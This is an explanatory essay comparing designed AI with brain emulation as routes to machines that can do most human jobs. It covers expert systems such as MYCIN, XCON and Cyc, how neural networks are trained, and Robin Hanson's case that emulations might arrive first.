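# Designed AI and brain emulation as two routes to machines that can do most human jobs

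## Two routes to a machine that can do a person's job

Researchers have proposed two broad ways to build machines that could do most human jobs. One is to design artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers choose the structure of a program and the way it learns, and the result is not a copy of any person. The other is to copy a working human brain by scanning it in fine detail, building a computer model of its parts and connections, and running the model. If the model reproduces the inner workings of that brain closely enough, it should behave as the person would. Such a model is usually called a brain emulation, which Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, shortens to "em".

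Designed AI exists and already does a good deal of paid work. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on that goal. But Hanson has argued since 1994 that brain emulations might be the first machines able to take over most jobs. Other writers expect designed AI to get there sooner, and some doubt that anyone will ever copy a brain well enough to be useful.

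### Most jobs, not one feat

Human-level machine labour means machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as people, at no greater cost. The definition includes cost because a machine that drafts contracts as well as a lawyer but costs ten times as much will not put any lawyers out of work.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, argued in 2005 for replacing the familiar Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with an "employment test." In a passage that appears in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he suggested measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines can perform acceptably. As worded in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), the test requires only that machines could automate a job completely, not that employers actually use them to do so.

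Surveys of AI researchers have set different standards. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) requires only that machines practise human professions "at least as well as a typical human".

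Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. The survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), with 352 respondents, included separate questions about when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Respondents put it much later, with even odds only after 122 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. These forecasts have aged, but experts seem to find it harder to imagine handing over a whole job than the tasks that make it up.

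*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) described two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University that played chess at grandmaster level but needed someone to type in the moves. The only robotic machine available for finding and moving the pieces was complicated and unreliable. Skill at a task that is hard for people turned out to be weak evidence that a machine could do the easy-looking tasks around it, and most jobs include many such tasks.

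There is also an economic reason. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson pictured all tasks as a landscape. People do the tasks on dry land, machines do those under water, and the water rises as machines get cheaper or smarter. While much of the land stays dry, each task machines take over tends to raise the value of nearby human tasks. When machines took over most of car assembly in the 1920s, machinists and car designers earned more, although saddle makers earned less. If machines take over nearly everything, few human tasks remain to gain value. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so such a change would affect the whole economy. Hanson measures the effect by the economic doubling time, which is how long the world economy takes to double in size. He puts it at about 15 years at present.

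### Writing new software or running the old

Hanson compares the two routes to two ways of getting a useful program that runs only on an old computer to run on a new one.

A program's owner can have programmers watch it at work, guess how it does what it does, and write new code. Designed AI is similar in that its makers look at what human minds can do and try to produce the same abilities by other means. In hand-coded AI, people write out the rules and knowledge themselves. In trained AI, which includes today's language models, they set up a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units, and a computer adjusts the strengths of the connections on data until the network performs well. The comparison fits hand-coded AI better. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had in mind people who design intelligent systems "from scratch", whereas developers who train a network get working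 software without understanding most of what goes on inside it. Training still differs from emulation because it searches for some program that does the job, rather than taking over the one in a person's head.

The owner's other choice is to write an emulator, a program that makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program on it unchanged. The programmer has to understand the old computer but not how the program works. Hanson told the science writer John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that emulating a brain would take cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and a model of how each kind of brain cell processes signals. He said none of the three was good enough yet, but all probably would be within roughly a century.

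A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along a fibre called an axon. A synapse is a junction where one neuron signals to another. Synapses differ in strength, so the same signal may make one neuron fire and barely affect another. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, down to single synapses.

Besides the map, a working em needs a neuron model, which is a set of equations describing how a neuron and its synapses respond to input. It also needs plasticity, the changes in synapses by which a brain learns and remembers. Without plasticity, an em might manage the job it knew on the day of the scan, but it could not learn a new one and might forget the morning's instructions by the afternoon.

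The technology writer Timothy B. Lee thinks the software comparison is misleading. Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, objected to Hanson's word for the process, "porting", because programmers can port only software they understand in some detail. Hanson means emulation, which works for computers, Lee argued, because their designers wrote a specification that lists exactly which details matter, so the emulator's author can ignore everything else. A brain has no designer and no specification, so anyone who models one must guess what to leave out. Lee expected the small errors in each model neuron to grow into large ones, as small errors do in long-range weather forecasts.

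He is right about the missing specification, but the weather comparison is weaker. A reader who replied under Lee's post pointed out that weather models keep producing realistic weather even though chaos in the atmosphere makes their forecasts fail after a few weeks. Similarly, an employer would want an em of a good lawyer to do sound legal work, whether or not it matched word for word what she would have written. Hanson had also argued that brain states are stable against small disturbances, so a good enough model of each small part should exist, "though it may be hard to find". At best, this supports the claim that such a model exists, but it leaves open how much detail the model needs and whether anyone can get that detail.

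### Simulation and emulation

People often use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguished them in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Zanichelli and colleagues still use the distinction. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but does not necessarily reproduce the internal processes that cause them. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing those processes at some chosen level of biological detail.

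Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter version in symbols. Let a system have an internal state x(t), let a rule f update that state using the inputs I, and let g read an output O(t) off the state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. It simulates the original if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if F is also the same rule as f once each state of one system is matched to a state of the other. Two systems with quite different rules can give matching outputs for a long time, but only emulation gives a reason to expect the match to continue.

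Brains do not fit the strict version well. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies that start in slightly different states will drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then behave in a way the original might have.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up a plausible one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory itself or report that it was missing.

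Recording much more of a person's life would still not provide enough information to reconstruct their brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that everything one could record of a person's experiences and actions over a lifetime comes to less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses among about 10²² possible connections, and the recording would have to contain enough information to determine both which connections exist and how strong each one is.

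The diary thought experiment makes emulation look slightly better than it should, because people also invent childhood memories and a faithful copy would do the same. It also isn't an argument against using trained AI as a worker. A system that learned from the writing of millions of people may draft a good contract even if it is a poor likeness of any one of them. The distinction between copying a person's habits and copying their causes matters most for the claim that ems could do almost any job. That claim assumes an em would handle an unfamiliar problem as the original person would, and there is reason to expect this only if the em copies the causes as well as the habits.

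Emulations also vary in how closely they match the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on several scales, including the accuracy of the connectome, the variety of cell types and the amount of plasticity. They call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. A model could meet all their minimum requirements for an emulation and still match the brain poorly.

### How the comparison developed

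Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of moving a mind out of its brain to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined synthetic parts gradually replacing brain cells. Moravec (1976) described a procedure for it in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. A surgeon, "probably a machine", examines a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that behaves as the clump does, and wires it in. The patient, who is awake, presses a button to switch between the neurons and the program and should notice no difference. The surgeon then removes the clump and repeats the process with the next. At the end the mind runs on a computer, where its owner can speed it up a thousandfold or copy it.

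Moravec expected designed machines to arrive first, possibly within ten years, and to outclass people. Uploading, as the process came to be known, would let people keep up by joining them. By 1993 he had moved his forecast for human-level robots to the 2030s and compared the methods directly. He wrote that imitating nervous systems was very slow and that conventional AI had dealt with about a millionth of the problem. He bet on robots that would gain abilities a few at a time, roughly in the order that animals had.

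In 1994 Hanson proposed the reverse order, with uploads arriving before human-level AI. He reasoned that designing a mind might be among the hardest tasks people ever attempt, so computers could match the brain's raw power long before anyone knew how to program them to think. In the meantime, somebody could copy the program that brains already run. Human labour would still be scarce, so the first uploads would be valuable workers and investors would pay to make more. His argument depended on AI being hard to design, which he described as his impression after nine years in AI research, though he added that many of his colleagues disagreed. He expected the upload era to end once human-level AI arrived at a competitive hardware cost.

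Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford that Hanson took part in. It concentrates on the technology and leaves the economics aside. Its central hypothesis is that emulating a brain requires only a full inventory of its low-level parts and the local rules by which they change, not an understanding of the brain as a whole. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this gave emulation a well-defined goal, whereas AI had no clear measure of how far off success was.

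In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson assumes that ems come first and works out what sort of society would follow. The age in the title begins when ems are "cheap enough to displace humans on almost all jobs". Hanson told Horgan that a scenario deserves a book if it has at least a one percent chance of happening. Most of the book is about the effects of ems, so a reader can accept much of it and still expect designed AI to arrive first.

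### Where the two sides part

Hanson's prediction that brain emulations will arrive before designed AI depends on designed AI staying hard for long enough and brain copying being easy enough. In 1994 nobody could point to a machine that did a broad range of office work, and Hanson did not have the evidence of AI's progress since then. Emulating a brain is a huge but well-defined task if a connectome and a modest set of neuron models are enough, but it is much further off if the emulation must also include hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the state of individual molecules.

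Employers will compare what an hour of each machine's work costs and what sort of worker they are getting, so succeeding first in a laboratory would not settle which machine they use. An em would have one person's skills and history and, as Hanson told Horgan, desires shaped by evolution. The makers of a designed system try to choose its aims. The two sides disagree about which would be easier to trust with a job, and about what people would owe to a worker that might have feelings.

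## What building AI by design has meant since 1956

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which suggested that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956. The project was based on the conjecture that people can, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. For the next three decades, most AI researchers tried to describe some piece of thinking that precisely and then wrote the description as a program.

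One of the proposal's seven topics was how to arrange "neuron nets" to form concepts, so the ancestor of today's trained AI was there from the beginning. McCarthy and colleagues suspected that the computers of 1955 were too small and slow to match the higher functions of the brain. But they thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

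### Search over symbols

Early AI programs mostly worked by search. A programmer represents a problem in symbols, as a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted moves, and the program tries sequences of moves until one reaches the goal. A state in chess is a position on the board, and a state in a mathematical proof is a list of the statements proved so far. Search becomes difficult because the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with their length. With three choices at each step, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 steps.

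Programmers therefore added heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually save time but can fail. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives the example of a safe with three dials. Trying every combination will eventually open it, while listening for the tumblers may open it much sooner or not at all.

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, which kept its search methods separate from knowledge of any one subject so that they could apply to many. These methods, such as breaking a goal into smaller goals, proved useful but weak. By 1975, when Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe wrote *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, researchers who wanted expert performance had turned to giving programs a great deal of knowledge about one field.

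### A chain of rules in MYCIN

Davis and colleagues were describing MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on antibiotics for bacterial infections of the blood. It was an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules. In 1975 it had about 200 of them. One says, in effect:

*If* the patient has a primary bacteremia (bacteria in the blood), the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut, *then* there is evidence of strength 0.7 that the organism is Bacteroides.

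Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives a rule that can follow it:

*If* the organism is Bacteroides, *then* choose a drug from clindamycin (0.99), chloramphenicol (0.99), erythromycin (0.57), tetracycline (0.28) and carbenicillin (0.27).

MYCIN ran such chains backwards. To choose a drug, it needed the organism's identity, so it searched for rules that end in an identity and found the first rule above. That rule has three conditions. If no other rule could establish one of them, the program prompted the doctor for the answer.

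In a sample consultation, the patient was a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood, and the doctor gave the gut as the suspected point of entry, with a certainty of 0.6. MYCIN multiplied the certainty of the rule's least certain condition by the strength of the rule, so this rule alone supported Bacteroides at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. After running other rules, the program listed six possible organisms and recommended two drugs, gentamicin for five of them and clindamycin for Bacteroides. When the doctor rejected clindamycin, the program recommended chloramphenicol, the other drug rated 0.99.

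A doctor could read each rule in English, and the program could report which rule had led to a question. Its developers intended it to support a doctor's reasoning, not replace it.

### What XCON saved, and what it cost to keep

The best-known commercial expert system, which Digital Equipment Corporation called XCON, replaced some human work. Digital sold VAX computers in so many combinations of components that orders often lacked something essential or included parts that did not work together. Technical editors checked every order by hand and had become a bottleneck. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes the program, which McDermott wrote to do this job.

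XCON ran its rules forwards, from the order to a finished layout. Under one rule, roughly, if a two-port disk drive had no controller and two unused controllers of the right type were available, XCON connected the drive to both. In 1980 it had 772 rules. To configure a typical order of about 90 components, it applied rules about 1,056 times, which took two and a half minutes of computer time. It searched very little, because the rules almost always determined a correct next step.

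Six experts checked XCON's work on 50 orders, spending an hour or two on each. They found 12 mistakes in its knowledge. McDermott corrected the rules that caused them, and the program then configured all the orders correctly. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Time's *Technology* put Digital's savings at $25 million a year.

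But Digital kept changing its products. Polit, an insider, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that XCON grew from about 750 rules to 2,500 in a few years, and that maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system. Digital's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, where McDermott worked, to take over XCON. Digital later trained its maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Soloway and colleagues' *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) reports that XCON had reached 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or some 60 changes a week. For each change, an engineer had to check that it didn't upset the rules that ran before or after. Wright (1993) cites Digital's own estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year.

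XCON did its job accurately and was well worth its cost, but it couldn't learn. People had to update its rules by hand, and those rules didn't help with any other job.

### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

Douglas Lenat thought expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked the everyday knowledge that people never bother to write down. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter that knowledge by hand. Lenat (1995) gives examples in *CYC*: people have to be awake to eat; you can usually see someone's nose but not their heart; and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

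Lenat deliberately put off machine learning. He argued that a program can learn only things close to the knowledge it already has, so people would have to enter about a million facts before Cyc could learn much by reading. In one of his examples, "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," the word "they" refers to the police, but it refers to the demonstrators if "feared" is replaced with "advocated." He thought statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases, although anyone who knows a little about police and demonstrators can settle them at once.

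By 1995 Cyc had taken a person-century of work and held about a million hand-written assertions, built from about 100,000 concepts. Each assertion was true only by default and in a stated context. The assertion that you can't see a person's heart, for instance, doesn't hold for a heart surgeon. There were still gaps in the rules, and Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. It had a rule that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but no rule that a statue must keep its shape.

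Liu, in *Cyc*, says that the project produced 30 million rules in 40 years, using 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, and finds no evidence that the system ever had general intelligence. Cyc did have customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing by inferring that two people knew each other because an organisation chart showed they had once sat next to each other. Few researchers outside the company used Cyc, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may be because it was closed to them. The secrecy makes Cyc an imperfect test of hand-coding, but the project ran for a long time with steady funding. In 1995 Lenat still expected Cyc to start learning from text within a few years.

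### The turn to probability

Experts are often unsure, and the builders of hand-coded systems dealt with this in different ways. MYCIN's developers considered probability theory but settled on their own certainty numbers. If one rule supported a conclusion at 0.42 and a second at 0.5, MYCIN combined them as 0.42 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.71. This is reasonable when the rules rest on separate evidence, but it counts a laboratory result twice when both rules depend on it. Lenat found that such numbers became unmanageable when dozens of people were making them up for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc mostly did without them and compared arguments for and against a conclusion.

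Probability theory has rules for combining evidence that account for how the pieces of evidence are related. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 infections involve a certain organism, and a stain turns pink in 90% of infections with it and 10% of those without it. The stain then turns pink in 45 infections with the organism and 95 without it, so the chance that the organism is present after a pink stain is 45 in 140, or about 32%. In 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a book on how to do this for many connected facts at once. The programmer draws a network of which facts directly influence which, and the computer works out how evidence about one fact should change the probability of the others.

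The move to probability met resistance. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson recalls presenting a paper on probability at the main international AI conference in 1991, where an audience member asked, "How can this be AI, since it uses math?" By 2012 he described probability as well accepted in AI, though he thought the field had come only a small part of the way to human ability.

Using probability also meant that some of a program's knowledge could come from data instead of experts. For example, a computer could count the cases in a hospital's records to estimate how often the stain turns pink. People still drew most of the networks themselves.

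### How training works

In trained AI, nearly all the numbers come from data. Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, which are the strengths of its connections. It adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the answer on. The weights are usually random at first, so an untrained network produces nonsense.

Training also needs a measure of error. For example, a toy network might have a single weight w and predict a number by multiplying its input by w. In the training data, the correct output for an input of 2 is 6. If w starts at 1, the network predicts 2, which is off by 4. Squaring that difference gives an error of 16.

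The computer then works out the slope, or how fast the error changes as w changes. Here the slope is −16, so raising w reduces the error. The computer raises w by a small amount, say 0.05 times the size of the slope, to 1.8. The prediction is now 3.6 and the error 5.76. Another step takes w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.1. With enough steps, w settles at 3, a value no programmer entered.

Written generally, with E for the error and η for the size of the step, the rule is

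w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w.

A large language model has billions of weights, and the computer applies this rule, or a refinement of it, to all of them at once. It finds the slopes by a method called backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works back through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to that error.

For a language model, the data are mostly human writing. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. The error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. The computer repeats this over trillions of pieces of text.

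To predict text well, a network has to learn much of what the writers knew. Today's language models correctly interpret Lenat's sentence about the police and the demonstrators, and they learned to do so from the kind of statistics he thought would never be enough. This is probably the clearest evidence that nobody needs to enter common sense by hand.

Developers then train the model further by giving it examples of good answers, having people rate its replies, and setting it tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a test. The computer still makes small adjustments to the weights, but the measure of success changes.

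Designers still choose the architecture (how the units connect and in how many layers), the objective (what the error measures), and the data. They also decide which tools the finished system can use, such as a search engine or a program that runs code.

Nobody writes a language model's weights by hand or gives it a rule for what "they" refers to. When XCON made a mistake, an engineer could find the faulty rule and split it in two. A language model has no such rule to edit, but its developers can train it on more examples, which may change its behaviour elsewhere, or include the right information in its input. This makes some updates easier. A company with a new product catalogue can give the model the catalogue, whereas Digital had to update XCON's rules when its products changed.

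### The bitter lesson and its limits

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the most effective methods over 70 years of AI research have been general ones that make use of more computation. Researchers usually work as if the amount of computing power were fixed, which leaves building in human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years a simpler method that uses much more of it overtakes the one built on human knowledge. The lesson is bitter because the knowledge researchers build in does help at first, and they are proud of it.

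Sutton's examples include the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It relied on a massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. But its builders also used grandmasters' advice on openings and on how to score a position. Cyc fits the lesson better, because its staff spent decades writing down knowledge that a neural network later learned from text.

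In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) object that a language model learns to produce plausible output, which may be false. More computation makes the output more plausible but doesn't give anyone a way to check it. A system that reasons from explicit facts can show every step and the source of each fact. Lenat and Marcus think trustworthy AI will have to combine both kinds of system.

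Developers have partly taken this course, though in a way that also fits Sutton's view. They connect trained models to calculators, databases and proof checkers, all of which follow rules that people wrote. These tools give exact results where a rule can produce them, but they don't supply the common sense that Lenat most wanted to write by hand.

DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the record but asks which problems the lesson applies to. Part of the answer may lie in how training works, since it needs a measure of error and many chances to apply it. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one. Someone who advises a company on a merger may wait five years to learn whether the advice was good, and even then people may disagree. Extra computation should help least with work like that, unless skills learned on other tasks carry over. In language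 models many do, but largely because the training text already contains what people have learned about mergers and many other subjects. Sutton's general methods have done best in office work by drawing on a large body of human knowledge that nobody had to write out as rules.

### What "designed" covers now

Hanson compares ems with "usual AI", by which he means algorithms that people code by hand, including statistical methods, a description that doesn't cover language models.

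"Designed" still fits AI if it refers to what the makers decide. They choose the structure, the objective and the data, none of which is copied from anyone's brain. A language model picks up many human habits from the writing of millions of people, but it develops its own pattern of connections to produce them.

Some systems come closer to imitating particular people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave a language model each person's full transcript and told it to answer a standard US social survey as that person would. The model matched about 69% of the person's own answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their earlier answers, so the model reproduced their answers roughly 85% as well as they did themselves.

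This is a good likeness by the standards of a survey, but it is still a simulation, like the model trained on a diary. The system may answer as a retired nurse from Ohio would even if nothing in it works as her brain does. A match on survey answers also does not show that it could do her old job as she did it.

Other researchers fit networks to recordings of brain activity. For *Foundation Model of Neural Activity Predicts Response to New Stimulus Types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 900 minutes of activity from the visual cortex of eight mice watching film clips. They trained a network to predict each recorded neuron's response to a video. The network could be adapted to a new mouse with little extra data, and it predicted responses to kinds of images absent from its training, such as moving patterns of noise. What it learned about a neuron's responses also helped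 predict the neuron's type and connections.

This network isn't an emulation either. Engineers chose its layers, which do not correspond to the wiring of a mouse's cortex. It contains no copy of the synapses and does not learn from visual input the way a mouse would. It covers tens of thousands of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain.

Some people nevertheless place such systems between the two routes, and Sandberg and Bostrom's notation helps to explain why. Interviews record only a person's outputs, O(t), while brain recordings capture some of the internal state, x(t), that produces them. If someone could record the whole state in enough detail, and train a network to correctly predict each next state from the present one and the inputs, the network would have learned the brain's update rule, f. It would then be an emulation, even though training had found the rule and no one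 had traced the wiring. The difference between fitting a network to a brain and copying the brain is therefore one of degree, and depends on how much of the state the recordings capture. At present they capture very little of it and miss the strengths of the synapses almost entirely.

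## The case that brain emulations come first

Hanson's case for emulations coming first starts with the point that a team copying a brain doesn't have to know how the mind in it works. He accepts that copying will be slow, and most of his argument is about why designing a mind should be even slower.

### Following the wires

Hanson explained why copying a brain might not require understanding it in a January 2020 essay, included in *Our Future*, Arjun Panickssery's collection of Hanson's blog posts. He describes the brain as a signal-processing system in which each part takes in signals from other parts, changes its state in response and sends signals on. A neuron is also a living cell full of complicated chemistry, but evolution built large animals by combining cells of a much older design, with small changes for each organ. Hanson infers that most of the complexity inside a neuron makes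 no difference to the rest of the brain. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit board can follow the wires and ignore whatever they don't touch. Hanson expects the same method to work on brains, as it already has for artificial eyes and ears.

He thought this tracing could take another century or more. But in defending *The Age of Em*, he said the date wasn't central to his case, because he expected ems to arrive before designed AI even if they took many centuries.

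Ems would also arrive abruptly, because an emulation does no useful work until it is finished, and then it could do almost any job that the person it was copied from could do. The absence of useful ems today is therefore weak evidence that they are far off. Hanson also has no record of partial successes from which to estimate when ems will arrive, so he puts most of his effort into estimating how long designed AI will take.

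### Asking researchers how far they had come

Hanson distrusts forecasts given in years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he doubts AI researchers' usual forecast of 40 or 50 years, partly because their dates for tasks don't match their dates for jobs. He thinks people are overconfident about anything abstract and distant, and that researchers who have spent decades on hard problems should be better at judging the progress they have seen than at predicting dates.

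So from 2012 he instead asked experienced researchers how far their subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a share of the distance from where it stood then to human-level ability. He also asked whether progress had noticeably sped up. He wanted them to judge the subfield as people had defined it 20 years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out an area that happens to have done well.

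The first answer was Hanson's own. At a 2012 conference on probability in AI, the demonstration that most impressed him was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated about 27% of its descriptions true and 8% relevant to the main events. He thought this was good for such a hard problem, and guessed that his part of the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance in 20 years. A few long-serving colleagues there roughly agreed. Over the next five years he added answers from people he met at workshops, conferences and talks.

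If a subfield covers a share *p* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, it needs another 20 × (1 − *p*)/*p* years. The last column below gives this figure for some of the answers.

| Year | Subfield and respondent | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Probability in AI (Hanson and colleagues) | 5–10% | none | 180–380 |
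| 2012 | Analogical reasoning (Melanie Mitchell) | 5% | none | 380 |
| 2012 | Knowledge representation (Murray Shanahan) | 10% | none | 180 |
| 2013 | Computer-assisted training (Wendy Hall) | under 1% | – | over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Natural language (Claire Cardie) | 20% | – | 80 |
| 2014 | Robotic grasping (Aaron Dollar) | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 |
| 2015 | Constraint reasoning (Francesca Rossi) | 10% | slower | 180 |
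| 2015 | Big data analysis (David Kelley) | 5% | faster | 380 |
| 2016 | Natural language (Henry Kautz) | 10% | faster | 180 |
| 2016 | Robotics (Jeff Legault) | 5% | faster | 380 |
| 2017 | Explanations people can understand (Thore Husfeldt) | under 0.5% | – | over 3,980 |

Hanson's figure of two to four centuries comes from the typical answer of 5 to 10%. He expected it to take even longer for most subfields to reach human level, since half of them progress more slowly than the typical one.

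The survey covers 14 named people and a few unnamed ones, all of whom Hanson happened to meet. They may not have meant the same thing by "human level". Rossi put constraint reasoning (finding solutions that satisfy many conditions at once) a tenth of the way there. For much the same kind of problem, Kautz said programs had matched human ability 20 years earlier, and Boi Faltings said they had already passed it by then. Researchers can see how far a field has come, but to express that as a percentage they also need to know how far it has left to go, which none of them knew.

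The extrapolation also assumes a constant pace. The summary in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* mentions only one respondent who noticed acceleration, but the table below it shows four, all from 2014 or later. Kelley, Kautz and Legault placed the acceleration within the previous two to five years, about when large neural networks trained on data began to outperform other methods in one subfield after another. So the survey picked up early signs of the acceleration that would undermine its forecast. Kautz's answer implied that AI would take 180 years to reach human level in language. Ten years later, language models draft contracts and write much of the software at the companies that build them.

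### Tangled brains and tidy programs

Progress may have been slow only because nobody had found the right method yet, but Hanson also has a reason to expect it to stay slow. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?* (2019), he compares the "code" in people's heads with the code they write.

Because memory is plentiful, programmers can write a new program for each new task and connect it to other programs by as few links as possible. This modularity lets them change one part without upsetting the rest. But they seldom spend long looking for the best overall organisation. As conditions change and patches pile up, the program becomes fragile and hard to alter, which Hanson calls rot, and eventually somebody rewrites it from scratch. About half of XCON's rules changed every year, which illustrates how much work it takes to hold off rot.

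Evolution couldn't build each new mental ability from scratch, because brain tissue takes up space and uses a lot of energy, and brains don't keep their software separate from their hardware. Each new ability required more tissue, the loss of an old ability, or a more efficient way to organise existing tissue. Hanson thinks that a very long search for efficiency produced general-purpose machinery in which each part serves many tasks. This machinery is hard to take apart, but it tolerates damage well, and its oldest parts show little sign of rot even though individual people become less flexible with age.

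If Hanson is right, engineers can't extract just the part of a lawyer's brain that understands contracts and use it separately. They would have to copy the whole brain, or else invest enormously in writing software that is equally well integrated. Software now has an advantage over brains because it runs on much faster and steadily improving hardware, but ems would run on that hardware too. Hanson therefore expects ems to win back many of the mental tasks that people had lost to computers. He would give ems the broad decisions that depend on many other decisions, and leave narrow, fast-changing tasks to ordinary software.

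He proposed testing the theory on code written by other code. If well-integrated brains write fairly modular code that rots, then this code should be more modular still and rot faster. Programmers do treat it that way. When they change a program, they run the compiler again to produce new machine code instead of editing the old. A commenter on the post gave the example of code generated from a database's layout, which programmers regenerate whenever the layout changes and rarely edit by hand.

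This account fits hand-coded software well, but it fits trained AI badly. A neural network has a fixed number of weights, and training has to fit everything the network learns into them. Hanson thinks a similar pressure shaped the brain, and the result is similar too. A language model's abilities are spread through the network, and nobody can easily remove one and run it alone. By his own reasoning, trained networks should share some of the brain's generality. Developers still replace their models every few months, which Hanson could reasonably count as rot. But they do so by rerunning training on more data, which is much easier than having people rewrite millions of rules.

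The division of labour he predicted has only partly held up. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), AI systems can often complete enormous software engineering (SWE) jobs when the result is easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. Size alone no longer puts a task out of reach. People may still have an advantage in work that is hard to check, which includes much of senior management.

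### One large discovery or many small ones

Even if AI is two centuries away on average, someone might find the missing idea next year. The chance of this depends on how much of progress comes in a few big advances, which Hanson calls its "lumpiness".

Suppose human-level AI depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, with an average wait of 200 years. As Hanson told AI Impacts, the chance is then 1 in 200 every year. Over 30 years that adds up to about 14%. Now suppose it takes 100 successive discoveries, each taking two years on average. The average wait is still 200 years, but the actual wait will rarely differ from that by more than 40 years, and the chance of finishing within 30 years is practically zero.

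Hanson thinks the real world is much closer to the second case. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he argued that most of the value in innovation comes from many small advances. The most-cited papers in a subject account for a fairly small share of its citations, and the pattern is much the same in every academic field. If progress came mainly from a few great ideas, a few papers should collect most of the citations. Records of the best locomotive of each period since about 1800 also show mostly smooth improvement. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* likewise found that single advances worth more than ten years of earlier progress seem to be rare in technology.

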